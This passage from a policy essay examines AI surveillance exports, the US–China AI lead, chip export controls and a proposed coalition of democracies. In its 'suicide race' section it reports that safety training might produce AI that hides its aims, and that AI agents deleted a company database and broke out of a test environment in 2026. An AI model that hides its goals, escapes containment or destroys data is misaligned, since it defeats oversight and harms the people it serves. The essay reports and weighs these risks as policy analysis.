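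Citizens of a partly free country can resist AI surveillance, as Serbians did. Huawei supplied thousands of cameras for Belgrade, many of them capable of facial recognition. Activists mapped the cameras and campaigned against a draft law that would have let police use them to identify people, and the government withdrew the draft in 2021 and again in 2022. But the cameras stayed, so a future parliament could still authorize police to use them this way. The PRIO researchers see this danger in equipment that outlasts the government that bought it.

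China is not the only supplier of AI surveillance. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Feldstein found it in at least 75 of the 176 countries he studied. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. He found that 51 percent of advanced democracies used these systems, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies, but his count did not measure how governments used them.

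More recent evidence shows Chinese and Western companies supplying the same government. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) traced how Pakistan built its systems for blocking websites and intercepting calls. The Canadian company Sandvine supplied an early version of the national firewall, which the Chinese company Geedge Networks later replaced using equipment from the American company Niagara Networks and software from a subsidiary of France's Thales. The German company Utimaco supplied the technology for intercepting calls, which can monitor at least four million phones at once. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that IBM, Dell and other American companies had also sold Chinese police much of the technology used to build China's surveillance system.

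Western governments have more control over these sales than over Huawei's. They can require export licenses, and companies can cut off abusive customers. In February 2025 the Israeli company Cellebrite stopped some Serbian customers from using its phone-unlocking tools after Amnesty reported that police had used them on a journalist and activists. But Cellebrite acted only because researchers had found traces on the victims' phones. A city's camera software leaves no trace that a victim can examine, so export rules for AI surveillance would need inspections after the sale.

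### What would show that safeguards hold

A safeguard proves itself when it stops a government from doing something it wants to do. Amsterdam's decision to abandon its fraud software is weaker evidence that safeguards work than it seems, because the city had come to doubt that the software worked. A police force that gave up an effective tool because a court or legislature ordered it to would be stronger evidence.

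In the United States, the data-broker gap offers a fairly clear test of whether legal limits work. If courts extend *Chatrie* to purchases, or Congress bans them, contract records should show agencies spending less on location data. If agencies switch to suppliers with vaguer contracts, or ask an allied government for the same data, the new rule will have changed little. Outsiders would also need to know how often agencies search for Americans, how often an independent official refuses a search, and whether agencies delete the data after a refusal. If officials never refuse a search, analysts may be requesting only justified ones, but it is more likely that the check is weak.

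The Anthropic case will show whether a supplier can set limits without losing most of its government business. Even a victory for Anthropic would protect the public only while other capable suppliers insist on similar terms, so a law that applied to all of them would be a better sign.

Hungary offers the most informative test of whether surveillance powers outlast the leaders who introduced them. The government elected in 2026 inherited the cameras and the law against Pride marchers, and though it has good reason to denounce them, it also has the same reason as its predecessor to keep them. For countries that buy their systems abroad, researchers could extend the export study by comparing purchases made before an election with what courts and election monitors allowed afterwards. If weak democracies with independent courts kept fair elections after buying facial recognition, and those without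 such courts did not, that would suggest the courts protected the elections. If elections deteriorated in both groups, buying the technology would itself be a warning sign, however good a country's courts looked on paper.

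## Whether a coalition of democracies can win and use an AI lead

A democracy that keeps its use of AI within the law could still face an autocracy with better AI. Amodei and others therefore want democracies to build the strongest systems first, deny rivals the means to build them, and use their lead to win over other countries.

### From an "entente" to a coalition

Amodei called this strategy an "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Hostile governments would eventually be better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The MIT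 physicist Max Tegmark (2024) quotes the passage in *The Hopium Wars* to attack it.

He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program that began sharing civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. That precedent is not entirely reassuring, because India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a more military version of the argument four months earlier in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI might be able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and then make a decade of progress in a year or less. He wrote that a lead of a year or two at that point could be as decisive as the advantage of the American-led forces over Iraq in 1991. He wanted the US government to run the effort with close allies. He also thought a comfortable lead would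 let a country spend some months making its systems safe, which it could not do in a close race.

Amodei's plan of June 2026 asks more of the members. They would:

- share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries
- adopt compatible rules on the cybersecurity, biological and loss-of-control risks of AI, and track terrorists and other misusers together
- spread AI's benefits, for example by approving AI-designed drugs jointly
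- defend one another, with enough AI-powered drones, cyberdefenses and secure computing for all of them
- reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home
- help one another cope with job losses, which can spread across borders

The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

A coalition strategy can work only if democracies are ahead in AI, their lead lasts, it gives them real power over their rivals, and they use that power well.

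### How far ahead the democracies are

In practice, the lead belongs to American companies and the rival is China. Researchers usually estimate the gap from open-weight models, whose parameters are free to download, and the best of these are Chinese. Raschka counts back from the day a model's parameters became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. The gap grew only because a lag measured this way increases by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

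The research group Epoch AI gives other estimates in its running list *Open-weight models* and in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute published its own figures in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

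| Ability | How far open-weight models lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 2 months at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, 3 months by December 3, 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability | 4 months on average between January and May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months in October 2026 | Barry |
| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 | AISI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months in September 2026 | Epoch AI |
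| Various, on benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Various, on benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Open models do relatively better on public questions, probably because their developers can train on similar ones. The choice of index also matters. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that on the model's launch day one widely used index ranked it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and above the flagships of OpenAI and Google. At the other extreme, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the American lead is six to nine months.

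All of these figures compare publicly available models. American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's case for a democratic lead, reports that Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models proprietary, so China's best open model may no longer be its best model.

Test scores also don't measure how much AI each country can run. If two countries had equally good models but the second had nine times the computing power, the second could run nine times as many copies. The gap between the United States and China is much wider in computing power than in test scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace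 the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one.

China is further behind in chip production than in its stock of chips, which suggests that much of its AI runs on foreign chips, some bought legally and some smuggled. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's flagship AI data center in Inner Mongolia and found that it had about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American one.

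Democracies therefore lead by months in model quality and by far more in the number of copies they can run. A country that adopts AI slowly can waste the second advantage. Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

### Whether the chips will stay out of reach

The United States has barred sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022 but has repeatedly reversed its policy on less powerful ones. In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argued at the time that such restrictions might buy time but were not a strategy, and that keeping foreign talent and funding research mattered more. Within months the administration allowed the H20 again, and in December 2025 Trump agreed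 to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. American Compass, a conservative think tank, called his reversal on AI chips a historic blunder.

The H200 matters because China cannot make a chip as good. It is an improved version of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told Congress in June 2026 that Huawei's latest chip still lagged the H100. As of early December 2026, Washington allows H200 sales to China case by case.

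Congress is close to passing stricter rules. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. If it became law this month, the ban would last until at least mid-2028.
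- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment.
- The Chip Security Act would require ways of checking where exported chips are, to catch smuggling.

The American Action Forum also lists the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centers outside China. Beijing has objected that the bills threaten global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Trump has been less consistent than Congress. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing him over his dealings with Xi Jinping in September.

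Chip sales are only one way for Chinese companies to keep up. They have also used smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that Washington and the American labs moved against all three at once in November, and he thinks the American lead has grown from 3–6 months to nine months. Anthropic argues that closing these loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company competes with Chinese developers and would profit if the argument persuaded Congress, but it points out that executives at Chinese labs also call the chip shortage their main constraint.

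The most common objection is that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that China began its largest investment programs years before the controls. This shows Beijing would have tried anyway, but the controls do help Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Money is another obstacle for China. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

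Electricity could work in China's favor. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes how China's rapid construction of power plants could help narrow the gap, while American data centers often wait for a connection to the grid. China needs chips to make use of that power, but if Huawei's output improves, it will be able to supply the new chips with electricity quickly.

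### What a lead of a few months can do

The clearest example so far comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws by itself. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. By the end of October, Epoch AI's researchers had shown that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Defenders therefore had about six months to use the better tool before a weaker but still dangerous one was available to everyone.

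A lead could matter much more once AI does most AI research. Suppose China is six months behind when AI makes American research ten times faster. If Chinese research speeds up equally, China will reach the current American level in about 18 days. If Chinese research doesn't speed up at all, that will take six months, during which the United States will make as much progress as it would in five years at today's pace. Parrack argues that computing power decides which of these cases is closer to the truth, because a country with more of it can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once.

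Better AI does not immediately produce a stronger army. Amodei's comparison of swordsmen and Marines assumed a gap of three years, longer than the lead Anthropic hopes for and several times longer than the current one. AI-designed weapons still have to be tested and manufactured, and China makes most of the world's small drones. A short lead would probably matter first in hacking, intelligence analysis and planning, where a government can use a new model within weeks. Such a lead would be hard to turn into lasting dominance over a country with nuclear weapons and its own strong AI.

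### A democratic coalition or an American one

Democracies make nearly all of the equipment an AI lead depends on. The American company Nvidia designs chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, Samsung supplies memory from South Korea, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Each country therefore has influence over the others, because it could withhold something they need.

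The data centers are far less evenly spread. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, report that Europe's major publicly known AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than a single site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no large publicly known ones. An ally without data centers would have to rent its AI from the United States.

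Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modeled how profitable a data center would be in different countries, and found that construction speed mattered most. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt center in the United States more than $500 million, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The United States and the United Arab Emirates ranked highest, followed by Finland, Canada and India. V-Dem classes the UAE as a closed autocracy and India as an electoral one, so two of the five most profitable places for democracies to build their AI are autocracies. Autocracies may even have an advantage, since residents cannot easily delay construction with lawsuits and hearings.

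The Gulf states pose a dilemma for the coalition. If it kept them out, it would lose fast construction, energy and capital, and they might turn to China. If it let them in, it would put large numbers of advanced chips in the kind of country that Amodei ranks as the third most worrying, after China and the leading democracies. American companies will operate the giant data center in Abu Dhabi and could stop running their models there, but they could not easily remove the chips.

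Under Amodei's plan, the UAE would have to give up AI-powered repression to join. That would be a big change for a government that sentenced Ahmed Mansoor, one of its best-known human rights activists, to ten years in prison after someone targeted his phone with Israeli spyware. Military alliances have often overlooked repression by their members. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and Greece stayed in the alliance after army officers seized power in 1967.

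The US order of June 2026 raised the opposite problem, which is how the strongest member treats its democratic allies. When Washington barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, it made no exception for allies, so British and Japanese engineers lost access along with Chinese ones. The government can have good reasons to restrict a model that is good at hacking. But if one member can cut off the others' access to the best models overnight, the others are closer to customers than allies, even if the coalition shares chips.

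The order may also have achieved little. That same month, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that downloadable models were already catching up with the restricted ones in cybersecurity. An ally worried about another order could switch to a downloadable Chinese model, which Washington cannot turn off. A treaty promising members access, or at least notice and a chance to object, would remove much of this risk but limit what an American president could do in an emergency.

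Nobody could easily enforce the ban on repression against the United States either. Amodei writes that members would keep full authority over their own affairs, yet he also requires them to have safeguards against AI-powered repression. A small member that broke this rule could lose access to chips. Other members would find it much harder to punish the United States, which holds most of the computing power, though the Netherlands and Taiwan would have some leverage. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, so the coalition's most important safeguards are those in American law, which have large gaps.

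### The "suicide race"

Tegmark's objection applies no matter who is ahead. He calls the competition a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner would lose too. He expects whoever builds AI that can match people at essentially all mental tasks to lose control of it, with everyone worse off as a result. He argues that if democracies scale up quickly, China almost certainly will too, both will cut corners on safety, and nobody, democratic or not, will control the resulting AI.

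He gives several reasons to think that developers are closer to building such AI than to controlling it. He says most safety training teaches models not to say harmful things rather than not to want them, which could produce AI that hides its aims. Advanced systems also combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and research on controlling these combinations has hardly begun. He challenges those who disagree to publish a plan for control. He does not believe companies that say they have a secret one, because they would have good reason to share it. Even a company that lost the race would be much better off if the winner could control its AI.

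This is harder to dismiss now than in 2024. AI agents deleted a company's database and broke out of a test environment in 2026, and they were much weaker than the AI he fears.

Supporters of the coalition share some of Tegmark's fear but reply that a lead makes caution possible. Anthropic argues that a close race would pressure companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments hesitate to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. Parrack concludes that the United States can slow down without losing its lead, because its main advantage is computing power, which it would keep during a pause. Even if five American companies split a nine-to-one advantage in computing power equally and China pooled all of its own, each company would have almost twice as much as China's single project.

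This reply assumes that the leader would slow down. American companies also compete with one another, so a bigger lead over China would not remove the pressure on them to hurry. Only a rule that binds them all could do that. Amodei has proposed one that would let the government block the release of models that fail safety tests.

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Governments would allow it under safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft, and would pause more general AI until its developers could quantify the risk, as jet engine makers do. This is harder to imagine in late 2026 than it was in 2024, because the best models are general-purpose systems that people already use for programming, research and office work. A regulator would have to restrict these popular products or set the limit elsewhere.

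The two sides disagree mostly about probabilities. Suppose that holding back would leave a 20 percent chance that an autocracy permanently dominates the world and a 5 percent chance that people lose control of AI, and that racing would cut the first risk to 5 percent. If racing raised the second risk to 15 percent, the total chance of disaster would fall from 25 percent to 20, and democracies should race. If racing raised it to 30 percent, the total would rise to 35 percent, and they should not. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. But the example shows that someone who fears autocracy as much as Amodei does could still reject his plan because they are more pessimistic about controlling AI.

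### Racing, war and the case for an agreement

A coalition that openly seeks a decisive lead also gives its rivals a reason to act before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to dominance in AI should expect others to sabotage its data centers, by hacking or even by bombing. Export controls may also give China less to lose from a war over Taiwan, because it needs the island's factories less if it cannot buy their best chips.

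Supporters can answer that weakness also invites attack, and that China was building up its forces around Taiwan long before anyone restricted its access to chips. The risk also depends on what the coalition demands. A Chinese leader who expects his country to stay independent and gain from AI has less reason to risk war than one who expects to lose power. Amodei's offer of benefits is meant to encourage the first expectation, but his aim to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes seems more likely to encourage the second.

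Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, objects to describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave argued that such talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it discourages cooperation and careful work and may start a real race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he found little evidence that China's government was racing toward superintelligence to dominate other countries. China's policies have stressed using AI across the economy. Specialists also discussed how the two countries' strategies differ in a June 2026 Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*

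His argument is a good reason not to assume the worst about Beijing's plans, but it is less reassuring about what Beijing could do. DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is human-level general AI, and Beijing could take over whatever such a company built, even if the government had not planned to.

Some critics of the race would prefer an agreement between the United States and China. Tegmark expects each government to adopt safety standards because neither wants to lose control of AI. He expects the two to then harmonize their standards and press other countries to follow. Checking compliance would be hard but not hopeless. Cottier and Bye estimated from public sources and satellite images that Huawei's data center could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware. Inspectors could probably use the same methods to find the largest sites, but not to learn what the computers inside were doing.

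Many people who want a lead also want an agreement. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports extending the American lead, developing technology to verify agreements, and keeping diplomacy possible, because a lead provides time and gives negotiators leverage. Anthropic also thinks talks with China have the best chance when the United States is far ahead.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that an AI lead may be more useful to democracies for surviving without an agreement with China than for getting one. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to put them under international control once an inspection system was in place. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the deal would have stopped its own program while the Americans still had their bombs. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their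 forces were roughly equal. If China were two years behind in AI, it might likewise see an agreement as a way to keep it behind.

### What a lead could do about repression

A lead would affect an autocracy's power over other countries much more than its power over its own people. China's army becomes weaker relative to its rivals if their AI improves, but its police only have to be stronger than Chinese citizens, and a two-year American lead in AI would not change that.

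China already has enough computing power for much of the surveillance that people fear, including having a model read everything a billion adults say. Small models are good enough for a first reading. Preventing this would require far tighter export controls than any Congress is considering, and export controls cannot take back a model that Chinese companies already have.

Controls could delay tools that do not exist yet, such as drones and software that replace police and soldiers. These may need a great many chips and models well beyond today's. A two-year lead would give Chinese citizens roughly two more years in which their government still depended on people who could refuse an order. The delay is valuable if something changes in the meantime, for example if a leader dies or the economy falters, but it does not by itself prevent the government from eventually getting these tools.

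The coalition would have more influence over autocracies that cannot build their own AI. It could rent them models on condition that they keep records and accept inspections, and cut them off if they used the models to hunt dissidents. A ruler who worries about depending on foreign engineers might refuse and buy from China instead, which becomes easier as Chinese models improve. The coalition's lead over China therefore matters most to people in third countries, because it determines how attractive Chinese models are to their rulers.

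The coalition could also offer AI directly to people living under censorship, as Amodei proposed in 2024. This conflicts with the policy of denying AI to adversaries. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, partly for security reasons, so Chinese citizens face restrictions from both their own government and American companies. If the coalition gave them access, some of that access would also help Chinese companies copy its models.

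The Cold War offers a rough precedent. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology, including computers, to the Soviet bloc. Some technology still got through. In the 1980s, companies in Japan and Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Soviet computing nonetheless fell far behind, but this didn't stop the secret police from jailing dissidents. Falling behind did help persuade Gorbachev that the system needed reform, as Caplan's account of why totalitarian regimes soften would predict.

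That took about forty years, and it worked through Soviet leaders losing confidence in their own system. Xi Jinping has blamed the Soviet collapse partly on officials whose convictions wavered, and he has spent much of his time in power trying to keep Chinese officials committed.
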